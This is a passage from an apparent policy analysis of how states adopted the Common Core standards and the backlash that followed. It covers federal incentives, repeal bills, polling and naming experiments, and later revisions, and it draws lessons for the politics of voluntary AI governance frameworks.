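The Congressional Research Service lists each state's adoption date, taken from the Common Core's own website. By August 2, 2010, 30 states and Washington, D.C. had adopted the standards, and nine more states followed before the end of the year. Six others adopted them later, bringing the total to 45, and Minnesota adopted only the English standards. Two later accounts give numbers that are too high. Jochim and Lavery (2015), in *The evolving politics of the Common Core*, write that 39 states had adopted by August 2010, and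 McGuinn and Supovitz give 46 for the whole of 2010.

The list's date for Wyoming's adoption, June 2012, is doubtful because Gewertz interviewed the head of the state's school board about its decision in the summer of 2010. The later date may be that of a final vote, or a mistake.

State boards of education decided whether to adopt Common Core in most states. In 36 states, governors or other officials appoint most of the board's members, so these boards are less exposed to elections than legislatures are. Legislatures directed, reviewed or approved the adoption in only seven states: Idaho, Illinois, Kentucky, Maine, Nevada, Oklahoma and Washington.

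Several states changed their schedules to meet the contest's deadline. Boards in Georgia, Missouri and Nevada moved their votes from August to June or July. Florida's board had no meeting before late September, so it scheduled a conference call for July 27. Oklahoma's legislature ordered the state board to act by August 1. Idaho, which had dropped out of the contest after the first round, waited, which a board member told Gewertz gave them time for "due diligence". Wyoming had also dropped out, but its board adopted the standards because a scheduled review of the state's own standards was under way.

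There was little open opposition that summer. In New Jersey, a mathematics professor who had helped write the state's earlier standards complained that the board had voted two weeks after the final text came out. The head of a special education group in Illinois said that almost nobody in the state had read it. Board members in New Jersey replied that they had followed each draft for months, and nearly 10,000 people had commented on the public draft in March. The process was open, but most parents did not know about it.

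David Griffith of ASCD, an association of educators, gave Gewertz a different explanation for the calm. He said standards were "somewhat abstract" to most people and that the curricula and tests based on them would cause more debate.

### How much adoption the contest caused

The Congressional Research Service lists 31 states as entering the second round, and 25 of them had adopted the standards by August 2. Only 5 of the other 19 states had. The list probably omits four second-round applicants, since Education Next counts 35, but the gap in adoption rates is wide whichever four states are missing.

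The contest had less visible effect on whether states eventually adopted the standards. Of the 46 states that entered at least one round, 43 adopted both sets, as did North Dakota and Vermont, two of the four that never entered. States that favored the standards may also have been more likely to enter, which would produce the same pattern even if the money had not changed any state's decision.

The Education Next study recorded when each state enacted a list of reforms that Race to the Top rewarded, on subjects such as charter schools, data systems and the use of test scores in decisions about teachers. States enacted about 10 per cent of these reforms between 2001 and 2008, and 68 per cent between 2009 and 2014. By 2014 winning states had enacted an average of 88 per cent, losing states 68 per cent and states that never applied 56 per cent.

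After adjusting for earlier reforms and other differences between states, the study found that winners were 37 percentage points more likely than non-applicants to have enacted a given reform. The effect for states that applied and lost was about half as large. The researchers also tracked three similar policies that the contest did not reward, including tougher graduation requirements. Winners adopted more of those too, but the difference was less than half as large. This suggests that winning states were already more active reformers and that the contest added to their activity.

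The surge among non-applicants is harder to interpret. The contest may have influenced states that stayed out. Alaska's governor, for instance, defended a new rule on teacher evaluation by pointing to the states that had already gone further. But the surge could also come from a national trend that would have happened without the contest. In a 2014 survey, about a third of state legislators said Race to the Top had a big or massive effect on education policy in their state, and 19 per cent said it had none.

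In *Presidential Prescriptions for State Policy*, Howell and Magazinnik (2017) combined the survey and the policy records with an analysis of governors' annual speeches and the states' applications. They concluded that the contest led states, directly and indirectly, to adopt more of the policies President Obama wanted. In *Financial Incentives in Vertical Diffusion*, Howell and Magazinnik (2020) found that states with stronger education budgets were more likely to carry out reforms with large upfront costs, which complicates the popular view that states gave up their independence because they were desperate for money.

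None of these studies gives a separate estimate for the Common Core. Event-history analysis, which follows every state that has not yet acted and estimates what raises or lowers its chance of acting in the next period, comes closer to the question. *The Common Core State Standards Initiative* (LaVenia, Cohen-Vogel and Lang, 2015) applied this method to adoption of the standards and found that a state's earlier standards-based reforms and its membership in national policy networks both influenced the decision. *Teacher Evaluation Reform*, a 2018 study of another policy that Race to the Top rewarded, found that the contest played a part, but that the most consistent predictor was whether a large school district in the state had already made the change.

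The contest almost certainly sped up adoption, because boards moved their meetings to fit its deadline. The Congressional Research Service concludes that nobody can say how many states would have adopted the standards without the contest and the waivers. Forty-eight states had joined the drafting effort by September 2009, but federal officials had already announced the contest, so it may have influenced their decision to join.

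### What state legislators proposed

To study the opposition, Jochim and Lavery used a database kept by the National Conference of State Legislatures, in which they found 785 bills related to the Common Core between 2011 and September 2014. They classed a bill as positive if it supported the standards or helped to put them into practice, and as negative if it was meant to stop or slow the standards, called for a review or declared the legislature's opposition. They classed 238 bills, or 30 per cent, as negative.

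They then checked each negative bill for eight issues, and a bill could raise more than one: local control, student privacy, accountability, testing, the role of parents, legislative oversight, costs and technology. They separately counted the bills that opposed the standards without giving a specific reason, and calculated the Republican share of each bill's sponsors.

| Year | States where a negative bill first appeared | Average Republican share of sponsors, negative bills | Average Republican share of sponsors, positive bills |
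|---|---|---|---|
| 2011 | 8 | 90% | 34% |
| 2012 | 7 | 98% | 49% |
| 2013 | 11 | 73% | 45% |
| 2014 (to September) | 16 | 88% | 59% |

Legislators introduced 45 bills about the standards in 2011 and 385 in 2014. The number of negative bills rose eightfold between 2012 and 2014. By then legislators had introduced at least one in 42 states, including Texas, Virginia and Alaska, which had never adopted the standards. Tennessee and Louisiana had the most negative bills, with 22 and 19, but neither legislature had revoked the standards when Jochim and Lavery wrote.

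The reasons for opposition changed as the bills multiplied. In 2011, nearly half of the negative bills named no specific issue, and the others concentrated on local control and legislative oversight. By 2014, fewer than 8 per cent named no specific issue. Privacy, testing, accountability, technology and the role of parents had become regular subjects, though none had appeared in 2011.

Democrats were more willing to sponsor bills on some of the newer issues. Republicans made up about 92 per cent of the sponsors of bills on local control and 87 per cent on privacy, but 73 per cent on testing, 72 per cent on costs and 61 per cent on accountability. Jochim and Lavery link the growing discontent among Democratic groups largely to the use of test scores to evaluate teachers.

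They conclude that opposition began with Republicans and widened to include Democrats as schools put the standards into practice. The evidence is strong for the change in issues but weaker for a change in party, since Republicans made up 90 per cent of the sponsors of negative bills in 2011 and still 88 per cent in 2014. More Democrats probably joined in as the number of bills grew, but they remained a small minority. Not all Republicans opposed the standards, and by 2014 they also made up more than half the sponsors of positive bills.

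Jochim and Lavery also ran an event-history model of the first negative bill in each state. The passage of time was the strongest predictor, and they found no clear relationship with party control. *Diffusion of Revocation* (Napier, 2014), an undergraduate thesis that supplied some of their data, did find one. Napier counted only bills that expressed disapproval of the standards or revoked them, and found 57 in 26 states from 2011 to 2013. In the thesis's monthly model, the odds of such a bill were nearly four times as high where Republicans controlled the legislature.

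The two results are compatible if Republicans led the early and more hostile attempts, while milder bills to delay or review the standards appeared almost everywhere by 2014. Napier's narrower count is the better measure of backlash, meaning an effort to reverse a policy, but with only 57 bills the estimates are fragile.

Napier also found that the odds of a negative bill were less than half as high in states where elected officials had decided to adopt Common Core. This fits the idea that people resist a policy less if they had some say in it, at least through their representatives. Jochim and Lavery similarly conclude that using politically insulated boards is "at best a temporary solution" for avoiding a fight.

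### Opponents with different grievances

The first organised opposition came from conservative media and the Tea Party, a movement against federal power and spending. In 2013 the Republican National Committee passed a resolution calling the standards an "inappropriate overreach to standardize and control the education of our children". Arne Duncan, the education secretary, had already publicly criticised legislators in South Carolina and Utah who wanted to withdraw, which gave people who suspected the standards were a federal programme another reason to believe it.

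McGuinn and Supovitz, who interviewed supporters and opponents, found that conservatives saw Common Core as a violation of states' rights and a threat to parents' authority. Some religious groups feared that schools would use the standards to teach socialism or acceptance of homosexuality. After the Supreme Court upheld most of the Affordable Care Act in 2012, activists who had fought "Obamacare" turned against Common Core as "Obamacore". The dispute about schools became part of a larger one about the president, which is close to what Schattschneider described.

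Opponents on the left organised later. The Badass Teachers Association, founded in 2013, claimed 39,000 members within a year. Its supporters and other progressive critics objected to test-based evaluation of teachers and to the influence of foundations and large companies. They suspected that textbook publishers and testing firms would profit, and argued that the standards did nothing about poverty. They also cited the Gates money, which had allowed the designers to avoid federal funding, as evidence of foundations' influence.

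The two camps shared some complaints, including too much testing, threats to student privacy and less freedom for teachers, but they rarely worked together. Although their members sometimes lobbied for the same bills, McGuinn and Supovitz found little direct contact between established groups such as teachers' unions and Tea Party organisations. The two researchers call this "parallel play", after the way small children play side by side but not together.

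Indiana is the main example. Erin Tuttle, a parent, discovered that her son's Catholic school had switched to the Common Core because a state voucher law required the school to give the state's tests. She told a state legislator, who also had not known that Indiana had adopted the standards. After a first repeal bill failed, Tuttle helped build a group called Hoosiers Against Common Core, which held rallies and spread its message through Facebook. She said no teachers' union helped.

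In 2012 Glenda Ritz, a Democrat and former union leader who opposed the standards, unexpectedly defeated the Republican state superintendent who had championed them. Ritz and the new Republican governor, Mike Pence, then both pushed for repeal. Their alliance ended as soon as the issue was settled because they disagreed about almost everything else in education.

### Whether federal incentives caused the revolt

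Hess blames the Obama administration for using incentives to push states to adopt quickly, and supporters for encouraging this by avoiding public debate. American news outlets mentioned the Common Core fewer than 4,500 times between 2009 and 2011, while more than 40 states were signing up. They mentioned school vouchers, which affected far fewer children, over 5,500 times in 2011 alone. As a result, he argues, many states adopted standards they weren't very committed to. The administration then denied any federal role while the president and the Democratic Party took credit for the result, which made opponents angrier.

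Hess would have preferred to start with about a dozen willing states, which could have designed a common test and let others join if it worked. New Hampshire, Rhode Island and Vermont had already developed shared standards and tests in 2005. Hess's proposal is reasonable, but nobody tried it with the Common Core, and a slower start might only have postponed the argument.

Defenders answer that the states led the project and that federal officials neither wrote nor required the standards. Brookings' *The complicated politics of national standards* calls the belief in a federal origin erroneous, but accepts that the grants, the waivers and the administration's loud support made it easy to hold. Several supporters told McGuinn and Supovitz that their own side had failed to explain the standards to the public. The national associations and state officials had each expected the other to do it.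 This explanation is probably partly true, although supporters have an obvious reason to blame poor communication rather than the standards themselves.

The timing is evidence against the simplest version of Hess's argument. The department announced its last state grants in December 2011, but the number of negative bills peaked in 2014, as states prepared for the first full year of teaching and testing under the standards. That pattern is consistent with opposition following visible burdens. It is not conclusive, because 2014 was also an election year and Republican activists had by then made the standards a national cause.

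The opponents' stated reasons give Hess more support. The earliest bills were mostly about local control and oversight, and they came when few pupils had seen a Common Core lesson and most of the costs were still to come. These opponents objected to how the standards had been adopted. By 2014 opponents were still making this objection, along with others.

States that stayed outside the incentives provide another test, though a weak one. Alaska and Texas never entered Race to the Top and never adopted the Common Core, but legislators in both still introduced negative bills. The Congressional Research Service lists five states that did not apply for the standard waiver, and four of them (Montana, Nebraska, North Dakota and Vermont) had no negative bills by September 2014. This is only weak evidence for the critics, because Nebraska had no Common Core to repeal, and the legislatures of Montana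 and North Dakota normally meet only in odd-numbered years, so they held no regular session in 2014.

Napier found that states with higher Race to the Top scores were less likely to see a negative bill, whereas one might expect more such bills there if the contest itself had provoked the opposition. Napier describes the effect as close to zero, but the estimate is for a single point on a 500-point scale. A state that scored 100 points higher than another had roughly half the odds of seeing such a bill. Similarly, four of the five states that had moved to replace the standards by 2015 had never won a grant. The money may have helped keep winners loyal, or the losers may have been less enthusiastic from the start.

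The hardest problem is that the incentives were national. Even states that ignored them were exposed to the political debate about them, so there is no unaffected group for testing whether people would have objected to the same standards without the money.

Federal incentives also affected how schools introduced the standards, so these two explanations for the backlash partly overlap. Both big teachers' unions supported the Common Core but objected to the timetable for using the new tests to judge their members. The contest and the waivers had set much of that timetable. In 2013 and 2014 the department let states delay the consequences for teachers, but support among teachers had already fallen by then. Jochim and Lavery argue that an earlier delay could have softened the opposition.

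Most plausibly, the incentives enlarged a revolt that also had other causes. They hurried the decision through boards that few voters watched, gave conservatives a real federal role to attack, and tied the standards to a policy that many teachers feared. The last effect is the most relevant to AI frameworks, which also get little public attention at first. If a government rewards firms for following a framework and attaches an unpopular audit or reporting duty to the same reward, people who had no objection to the framework's contents could turn against it.

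## Surveys and experiments: why people opposed Common Core, and what they think of AI rules

Many Americans had never heard of the Common Core while their legislators were introducing bills against it. Education Next's *No Common Opinion on the Common Core* (2014) reports that in the spring of 2014 only 43 per cent of adults said they had heard of the standards before the survey. *Poll results reveal Americans are skeptical about common core* (2014) cites a University of Connecticut poll in which 39 per cent had heard of the Common Core and 95 per cent had heard of No Child Left Behind. People who had not heard of the standards could still answer questions about them, so the results depended a lot on how the pollster described them.

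### Support and opposition from 2013 to 2021

Education Next, an education policy journal, polls a representative sample of several thousand adults each year and usually a separate sample of teachers. From 2014 its question explained that the Common Core standards were the same across the states, and that states using them would hold schools accountable for their performance. It then asked whether respondents supported or opposed the standards in their own state. A second group, chosen at random, answered the same question without the words "Common Core". These are the percentages in Education Next (2022):

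| Year | Public support | Public opposition | Republican opposition | Democratic opposition | Teacher opposition | Public support without the name |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2013 | 64 | 13 | 14 | 12 | 12 | not asked |
| 2014 | 53 | 26 | 37 | 17 | 40 | 68 |
| 2015 | 49 | 35 | 50 | 25 | 50 | 54 |
| 2016 | 42 | 42 | 53 | 32 | 51 | 55 |
| 2017 | 41 | 38 | 51 | 28 | 44 | 61 |
| 2018 | 45 | 38 | 50 | 30 | 51 | 61 |
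| 2019 | 50 | 40 | 47 | 36 | 46 | 66 |
| 2020 | 43 | 38 | 50 | 28 | 53 | 53 |
| 2021 | 43 | 35 | 50 | 22 | 54 | 59 |

Opposition to Common Core rose from 13 per cent in 2013 to 35 per cent in 2015 and peaked at 42 per cent in 2016. Some of the change between 2013 and 2014 may come from the wording, because the 2013 question asked about adopting the standards and later ones asked about using them. But opposition rose by 16 points between 2014 and 2016, when the wording stayed the same.

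Republicans turned against the standards faster than Democrats did. The journal's 2014 article and its later data file both put Republican support at 43 per cent in 2014, but the article gives 57 per cent for 2013 and the data file gives 64, so the size of this first drop is uncertain. In 2014, 57 per cent of moderate Republicans supported the standards, compared with 23 per cent of those who called themselves extremely conservative.

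Opposition rose fastest among teachers, more than tripling in a single year to 40 per cent while schools were putting the standards into practice. Patrick McGuinn, writing in Phi Delta Kappan in 2015, cites a Gallup poll in which 76 per cent of teachers supported the goals of the Common Core, but only 27 per cent supported using computerised tests to measure students' performance and 9 per cent supported using the scores to evaluate teachers. This fits the view that the policies attached to the standards caused much of the opposition.

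The general public objected less to testing than teachers did. In Education Next's *The 2015 EdNext Poll on School Reform* (2015), 67 per cent of the public supported the federal requirement to test students every year, and only 25 per cent thought parents should be able to withdraw their children from state tests. Teachers were almost evenly divided on the annual tests. Testing therefore explains teachers' opposition to Common Core better than the public's.

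Support for Common Core partly recovered after 2017. Education Next's *Public Support Grows for Higher Teacher Pay and Expanded School Choice* (2019) reports that half the public was in favour by 2019 and that the gap between the parties had shrunk to six points. Support later fell again, but opposition stayed below its 2016 peak.

### What happened when pollsters left out the name

In the 2014 experiment, leaving out the words "Common Core" raised support from 53 to 68 per cent. Republican support rose from 43 to 68 per cent and Democratic support from 63 to 69, which narrowed the gap between the parties from 20 points to one.

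The name was only part of the problem. In 2015 support for the unnamed standards fell by 14 points, and the gap between the two versions of the question shrank to five points. Education Next suggested that the public debate had become so energetic that people recognised the issue without its name. By 2017 the gap had widened again, to 20 points among the public and 32 among Republicans, according to *The 2017 EdNext Poll on School Reform* (2017).

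A Louisiana survey repeated the experiment in 2015, at the height of Governor Jindal's campaign against the standards. Education Next's *Partisanship and Public Opinion on the Common Core* (2015) reports that support was 39 per cent when the question used the name "Common Core" and 67 per cent when it didn't. Among Republicans, support was 22 per cent with the name and 71 per cent without it. The effect was larger than in the national poll, which suggests that a prominent political fight makes a name more divisive, although the two surveys used different methods.

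The words "Common Core" probably don't explain why support was lower when a question used the name, since naming No Child Left Behind had a similar effect. In the last years of George W. Bush's presidency, support for that law was markedly lower when a question named it than when it described the law's provisions. The drop was mainly among Democrats. In both cases, it was concentrated in the party opposed to the president whom people associated with the policy.

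These experiments show that the name "Common Core" reduced support, but not which association was responsible. One person may think of President Obama and another of a child's mathematics homework. The experiments also don't show that 68 per cent of Americans supported the Common Core without knowing it, because someone can like the idea of shared standards and still dislike the ones that states adopted.

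Another phrase in the question also affected the answers. The Cato Institute (2015), a libertarian think tank, complained that the promise to hold schools accountable biased the question in the standards' favour. Education Next had tested this in 2015 by removing the phrase for a third group. Among the public, support for the Common Core fell from 49 to 39 per cent, while opposition barely changed and more people gave no opinion. Among teachers, removing the phrase raised support from 40 to 44 per cent and cut opposition from 50 to 43. The phrase therefore increased public support, as the Cato Institute suspected, but made the standards less attractive to teachers, whose work would be judged by the tests.

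Researchers have also tested how learning a president's position changes people's views. In 2017, telling people that President Trump opposed the Common Core raised opposition among Republicans by five points but had almost no net effect on the public as a whole. In 2009, President Obama's endorsement had moved both parties towards his position on charter schools, vouchers and merit pay, but a year later it no longer moved Republicans. LA School Report describes an analysis of presidential endorsements of 18 education proposals, in which the average shift was just 0.02 points on a five-point scale. A president's support is therefore a poor way to make a standard more popular, and it can easily divide the parties.

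### Who opposed the standards in California

The most detailed evidence on individual opponents comes from a poll of 2,350 registered California voters in August 2015. The University of Southern California's Rossier School of Education ran it with Policy Analysis for California Education (PACE), a research centre. Twenty-nine per cent opposed the Common Core, and 30 per cent were neutral or unsure.

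The researchers used logistic regression, a method for yes-or-no outcomes, to estimate how various characteristics were related to whether a voter opposed the standards. The method compares people who differ in one characteristic but are alike in the others included in the analysis, and it expresses the result as an odds ratio.

Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it does not. If a voter who approved of President Obama had a 25 per cent chance of opposing the standards, the odds would be 25 to 75, or 0.33. Voters who disapproved of him had an odds ratio of 1.92 compared with those who approved, so their odds would be 0.33 times 1.92, or 0.64. Dividing 0.64 by 1.64 turns these odds back into a chance, 39 per cent. That is 14 percentage points higher, an increase of a little over half, but people often misread an odds ratio of 1.92 as a 92 per cent increase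 in the chance. The mistake matters less for rare events, since a 1 per cent chance would become about 1.9 per cent.

The table shows the same calculation for the study's main results. The researchers added characteristics in stages, so the estimates come from different versions of the model.

| Characteristic | Odds ratio | What a 25% chance of opposing becomes |
|---|---|---|
| Disapproves of President Obama | 1.92 | 39% |
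| Thinks California's schools have enough funding | 1.52 | 34% |
| Scores one point higher on a scale of opposition to testing | 1.55 | 34% |
| Claims to know "a lot" about the standards, compared with nothing | 2.50 | 45% |
| Believes the standards limit teachers' creativity | 2.50 | 45% |
| Believes states could not add content | 1.64 | 35% |
| Believes the federal government required adoption | 0.89 | 23%, too small a difference to distinguish from chance |

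Views of President Obama explained much of the difference between the parties. Republicans' odds of opposing Common Core were 1.90 times those of Democrats in the first version of the model, and 1.29 times once the researchers accounted for views of Obama. This supports the idea that the dispute over schools had become part of a larger one about the president. But the poll cannot show which opinion came first, and some voters may have thought less of Obama because of his education policies.

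Parents of school-age children were no more likely than other voters to oppose the standards. This doesn't fit well with the theory that backlash follows burdens people can see, because parents had the best view of new homework and tests. Education Next's 2015 national poll also found little difference. Among people who said their district used the standards, 53 per cent of parents and 51 per cent of all adults thought the effect on schools was negative. The theory fits teachers better, since they had to change their own work and turned against the standards sooner than the public did.

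Voters who said they knew more about the Common Core were also more likely to oppose it. The 2014 University of Connecticut poll found them more sceptical, and a national poll that year by Gallup and Phi Delta Kappa (PDK), an educators' association, found less support among people who claimed to know "a great deal". But respondents were rating their own knowledge, and many Americans were badly informed. In 2015, 58 per cent did not know whether their district used the Common Core, and 24 per cent of residents in states without it believed their district used it.

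In the California study, the odds ratio linking a claim to know a lot about the standards with opposition to them fell from 2.50 to 1.90 when the researchers controlled for specific beliefs about the standards, including some false ones. Part of what people called knowledge was therefore a set of unfavourable beliefs. The remaining link could mean that learning about the standards put people off, or that opponents had a stronger reason to read about them.

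### Why federal involvement could matter without predicting opposition

The California result on federal requirements appears to contradict the PDK/Gallup poll. *Americans Wary of Federal Influence on Public Schools* (Calderon, 2014) reports on that poll's telephone interviews with 1,001 adults in May and June 2014. Interviewers read four possible reasons to people who opposed having local teachers use the standards. Of these opponents, 40 per cent called the federal government's role in initiating the standards a very important reason, and another 22 per cent called it somewhat important (McGuinn). In California, however, voters who believed that the federal government had required adoption were no more likely to oppose the standards than other voters.

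The two surveys asked different people about different things. PDK and Gallup asked opponents to rate their reasons, while the California researchers compared opponents with everyone else. A reason can matter to many opponents and still not predict opposition if supporters hold the same belief.

For example, suppose that 30 of 100 opponents and 60 of 200 other voters believe the federal government required adoption. The belief is equally common in both groups, so it does not help predict whether someone is an opponent. Yet all 30 opponents might sincerely call it very important, while the 60 others may not mind federal involvement or may even like it.

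In 2015, 41 per cent of Americans wanted the federal government to play the largest role in setting education standards, almost as many as the 43 per cent who preferred the states. But when people in the PDK/Gallup poll were asked who should have the greatest influence over what schools taught, only 15 per cent chose the federal government and a majority chose local school boards. Someone could easily want national goals and still object to federal officials choosing the lessons.

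The two surveys also differed in wording. PDK and Gallup referred to the federal government initiating the standards, while the California poll asked whether the federal government had required states to adopt them. A voter could know that adoption was optional and still resent the pressure of grants and waivers. The states' associations had started the project, but the PDK/Gallup item presented federal initiation as fact, so it could not measure how many opponents already believed the federal government was responsible for starting it.

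The California estimate also controlled for opinion of Obama. If people disliked the standards because they disliked his administration's involvement, much of that effect would be attributed to disapproval of him. The estimate for the belief about a requirement therefore includes only what that belief added among voters with similar views of Obama and of several education policies.

Guessing by respondents could have weakened the relationship further. In Louisiana, 43 per cent of one group correctly said that state and local authorities chose textbooks under the Common Core. When another group heard the opposite claim, that the federal government chose them, only 12 per cent called it false. Answers this inconsistent are unreliable predictors. Even so, the California estimate makes a large effect unlikely, since the true odds ratio plausibly lies between about 0.7 and 1.1.

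Opponents were more consistent in their concern about teachers' freedom. In the PDK/Gallup poll, 65 per cent of opponents called the loss of teachers' flexibility a very important reason, well above the share who said the same about the federal government having initiated the standards. In California, the belief that the standards limited creativity was also one of the strongest predictors of opposition. In 2014, Education Next asked a national sample of people who had heard of the standards about three beliefs. Supporters and opponents differed significantly only on whether local districts could still choose textbooks and materials. Among supporters, 64 per cent said they could, compared with 30 per cent of opponents.

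This is good evidence that people disliked what they thought the standards did in classrooms, although some may have opposed the standards first and then readily agreed that they stifled teachers. The federal role still mattered, partly because voters who associated the standards with Washington could blame the federal government for whatever they disliked in the classroom.

### Whether the misconceptions were really wrong

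Morgan Polikoff, a University of Southern California professor, said in a summary of the California poll that misinformation was "almost certainly driving some portion of the opposition". The Cato Institute replied that two of the supposed errors were partly true. It said that no federal official had ordered states to adopt the Common Core, but that a well-informed person could reasonably believe the grant contest and the waivers had imposed it in practice.

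The Cato Institute also disputed the pollsters' decision to count as true the statement that the Common Core applies only to English and mathematics. The Common Core includes literacy standards for history, science and technical subjects, so people who answered "false" may have read it more carefully than those who answered "true".

These objections are fair to the respondents, but the federal claim is still incorrect as worded. Several states never adopted the standards, which would have been impossible if the government had required them. A true-or-false item cannot distinguish an order from an offer that is hard to refuse. That distinction is the main issue with any adoption incentive, so pollsters would do better to describe the incentive and ask whether respondents consider it fair.

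Some accounts also exaggerate how misinformed people were. Of Americans who had heard of the Common Core, 15 per cent correctly said it was false that the federal government would receive detailed data on individual students. McGuinn writes that 85 per cent believed the claim, but that figure includes people who said they did not know.

### An experiment in correcting misconceptions

A short text can correct such beliefs, at least for a week. Aguilar, Polikoff and Sinatra (2018), in *When public opinion on policy is driven by misconceptions, refute them*, recruited 600 people through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website that pays people small sums for online tasks. Half read a 300-word "refutation text", which states a misconception and explicitly refutes it with evidence. The other half read a shortened newspaper article on the Common Core that gave much of the same information in a conventional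 format.

The refutation text addressed three claims: that states could not add content, that the standards required more testing, and that the Obama administration had created them. Participants answered the same five factual questions before reading, immediately afterwards and a week later. Education Next, which also published the study, gives these results:

| Measure | Group | Before | Immediately after | One week later |
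|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers out of five | Refutation text | 1.44 | 3.72 | 3.30 |
| Correct answers out of five | Newspaper article | 1.27 | 2.62 | 2.37 |
| Wrong beliefs out of five | Refutation text | 1.77 | 0.83 | 1.07 |
| Wrong beliefs out of five | Newspaper article | 1.72 | 1.47 | 1.62 |

The refutation text most clearly changed beliefs about testing. Before reading it, 53 per cent wrongly believed that the Common Core required more tests. That fell to 17 per cent immediately afterwards and was 22 per cent a week later. The text also removed the difference between Obama's opponents and supporters in how many misconceptions they held.

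The refutation text did not address the claim that the federal government had required adoption, and the two groups scored almost the same on that item after reading. Fifty-eight per cent of those who read the refutation text answered correctly, compared with 57 per cent of those who read the article. Both groups had improved a lot, probably because both texts described how states came to adopt the standards.

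The effect on support is less certain. Both groups initially averaged between 2.8 and 2.9 on a five-point scale, just below the middle. Afterwards the refutation group averaged 3.48 and the article group 3.30, a difference that narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. Reading about the standards seems to have improved opinions in both groups, and there is only weak evidence that the refutation format did more.

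The refutation text was also selective. It included the fact that no federal official wrote the standards but left out the grants and waivers that encouraged states to adopt them, which opponents would have considered the most important omission. A text with both facts might have corrected the same errors without making the standards more popular.

About 30 per cent of the participants did not return after a week, though those who did were statistically similar to the original group. The Fordham Institute's *Refuting common Common Core misconceptions* says that the participants had chosen to take part and that nobody knows whether the effect lasted longer than a week. It also says the measured effect would probably have been larger if the comparison group had read nothing about the Common Core. In ordinary political life, people would also hear replies from the other side, as they did throughout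 the fight over the standards. *Refutation Texts*, a 2019 journal article, extended the method to charter schools.

### What Americans think of AI rules

In a February 2026 Pew Research Center report, 67 per cent of Americans had little or no confidence in the US government to regulate AI effectively, and 40 per cent expected AI to have a negative effect on society over the next 20 years (Liu 2026, *How AI’s Soft Law Sandcastles Can Become Hard Law Skyscrapers*).

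People may lack confidence in the government because they expect officials to give in to technology companies, or because they expect them to interfere with useful products. Liu, who wants tested voluntary frameworks to become binding law, asks whether frameworks that make the government a partner instead of an enforcer can reassure the public. If distrust mainly reflects a fear of weak rules, it will lead to demands for stricter rules rather than a campaign for repeal.

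Both Pew figures measure doubts about the government, not opinion of the AI RMF or of voluntary standards in general, so they are a poor basis for predicting a revolt against AI frameworks. As national totals, they also do not show whether Republicans and Democrats distrust the government to the same extent or for the same reasons.

Even if a poll asked directly about the AI RMF, the answers would be hard to interpret. Fewer than half of Americans had heard of the Common Core four years after its publication, although it affected most of the country's public schools. The AI RMF, a guide to managing risk inside organisations, is probably much less familiar. Many respondents would be reacting to the pollster's summary, so including words such as "safety" or "federal" could easily change the result.

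High public approval would not do much to protect an AI framework from a backlash. Support for the Common Core fell from 64 to 42 per cent in three years, once people had heard more about it and schools had begun to use it. A favourable poll on an AI framework today would mainly show that no campaign against it had reached the public yet.

Surveys of the people who have to apply a framework should give earlier warning of a backlash than surveys of the public, because teachers turned against the Common Core before most of the public did. For AI, these people include engineers, compliance staff and purchasing officials. A useful survey would have separate questions about the framework's contents, its paperwork and any penalties tied to it, since teachers often supported the goals of the Common Core but not the use of test scores to judge teachers.

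A naming experiment could also show whether party politics has begun to affect opinion. Pollsters could describe a voluntary guide to AI risk to everyone and tell a randomly chosen half that a federal agency wrote it. If Republicans and Democrats agreed about the guide only when they weren't told who wrote it, the agency's name would have begun to divide them. Names already matter in this field, as the Trump administration showed when it renamed NIST's AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

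Researchers could tell another randomly chosen group that firms must follow the guide to win government contracts. Comparing this group's answers with those of people told only that the guide was voluntary would measure the effect of the incentive. The Common Core naming experiments could not isolate that effect, because respondents who heard the name were reacting to everything they already associated with the standards, including the grants, the tests and the president.

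## Follow-up studies: what survived of Common Core

Most states that adopted the Common Core kept it, or something close to it, through years of repeal bills and falling support in the polls. *Clarifying Common Core* (Sparks, 2017) reports a count by the research firm Abt Associates in which 8 of the 46 adopting states had repealed or withdrawn the standards by January 2017, 21 had changed them or were doing so, and 17 had left them as they were. The tests that states developed together lost far more support, and Congress banned the federal incentives.

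### Which states left, and when

Indiana, South Carolina and Oklahoma passed repeal laws in 2014, when the number of bills against Common Core peaked. The table lists only the best-known departures and large revisions.

| State | Years | What the state did |
|---|---|---|
| Indiana | 2014 | Repealed the standards and adopted its own, which most observers considered very similar |
| South Carolina | 2014–15 | Passed a law to replace the standards, then adopted new ones |
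| Oklahoma | 2014–16 | Repealed the standards, then adopted new ones |
| Missouri | 2014–16 | Passed a law ordering new standards, then adopted them |
| North Carolina | 2014–17 | Set up a review by law, then replaced the standards in stages |
| Tennessee | 2015–16 | Passed a law ordering a review, then adopted new standards |
| West Virginia | 2015–16 | Replaced the standards by a vote of the state board |
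| Arizona | 2016 | Replaced the standards by a vote of the state board |
| Louisiana | 2016 | Changed a reported 21 per cent of the standards |
| New York | 2017 | Revised and renamed the standards but kept much of their structure |
| Florida | 2019–20 | Replaced the standards after an order from the governor |
| Georgia | 2021–23 | Replaced the mathematics standards, then the English ones |

Counts of the states that dropped or revised Common Core vary because sources use different criteria. Jochim and Lavery counted five states that had rescinded the standards as of early 2015. Education Week's *Snapshot* (2016) listed a state as a Common Core state until officials made a final decision to rewrite or replace the standards. Achieve's *Strong Standards* (2017) counted 24 states that had revised them, including both Oklahoma, which repealed them, and California, which changed little.

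A replacement is not always a sign of backlash. Most states revise their standards every seven to ten years, according to Education Week (2017). Georgia changed its standards more than a decade after adopting the Common Core, when a revision was due anyway, although its governor had also promised to get rid of the Common Core.

Dozens of states still used the mathematics standards in 2025, some under other names, according to Piedmont Exedra's *Some 15 years after disastrous debut, Common Core Math endures* (2025). In Wisconsin they remained largely intact.

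### How much of the text changed

Achieve, which had helped launch the project, examined whether the revised standards in the 24 states would still prepare pupils for college and work. In English, its reviewers looked for seven elements, such as phonics in the early grades and the use of evidence from a text, and found all seven in 20 states. Results in mathematics were more mixed. Eighteen states matched at least 10 of 11 indicators strongly or moderately, but Indiana, Missouri, Oklahoma, Pennsylvania and South Carolina had a strong match on five or fewer.

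One of the mathematics indicators was whether pupils learn to solve pairs of linear equations algebraically by the end of eighth grade. Seventeen of the 24 states required this in full, and New York required it only for equations with whole-number coefficients. Five others, including Indiana and Ohio, asked eighth-graders only to find the solution on a graph. Oklahoma left the whole topic to high school.

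Achieve judged the new texts against a list of criteria and did not compare them with the old texts line by line. A state could therefore reword every sentence and still meet all the criteria.

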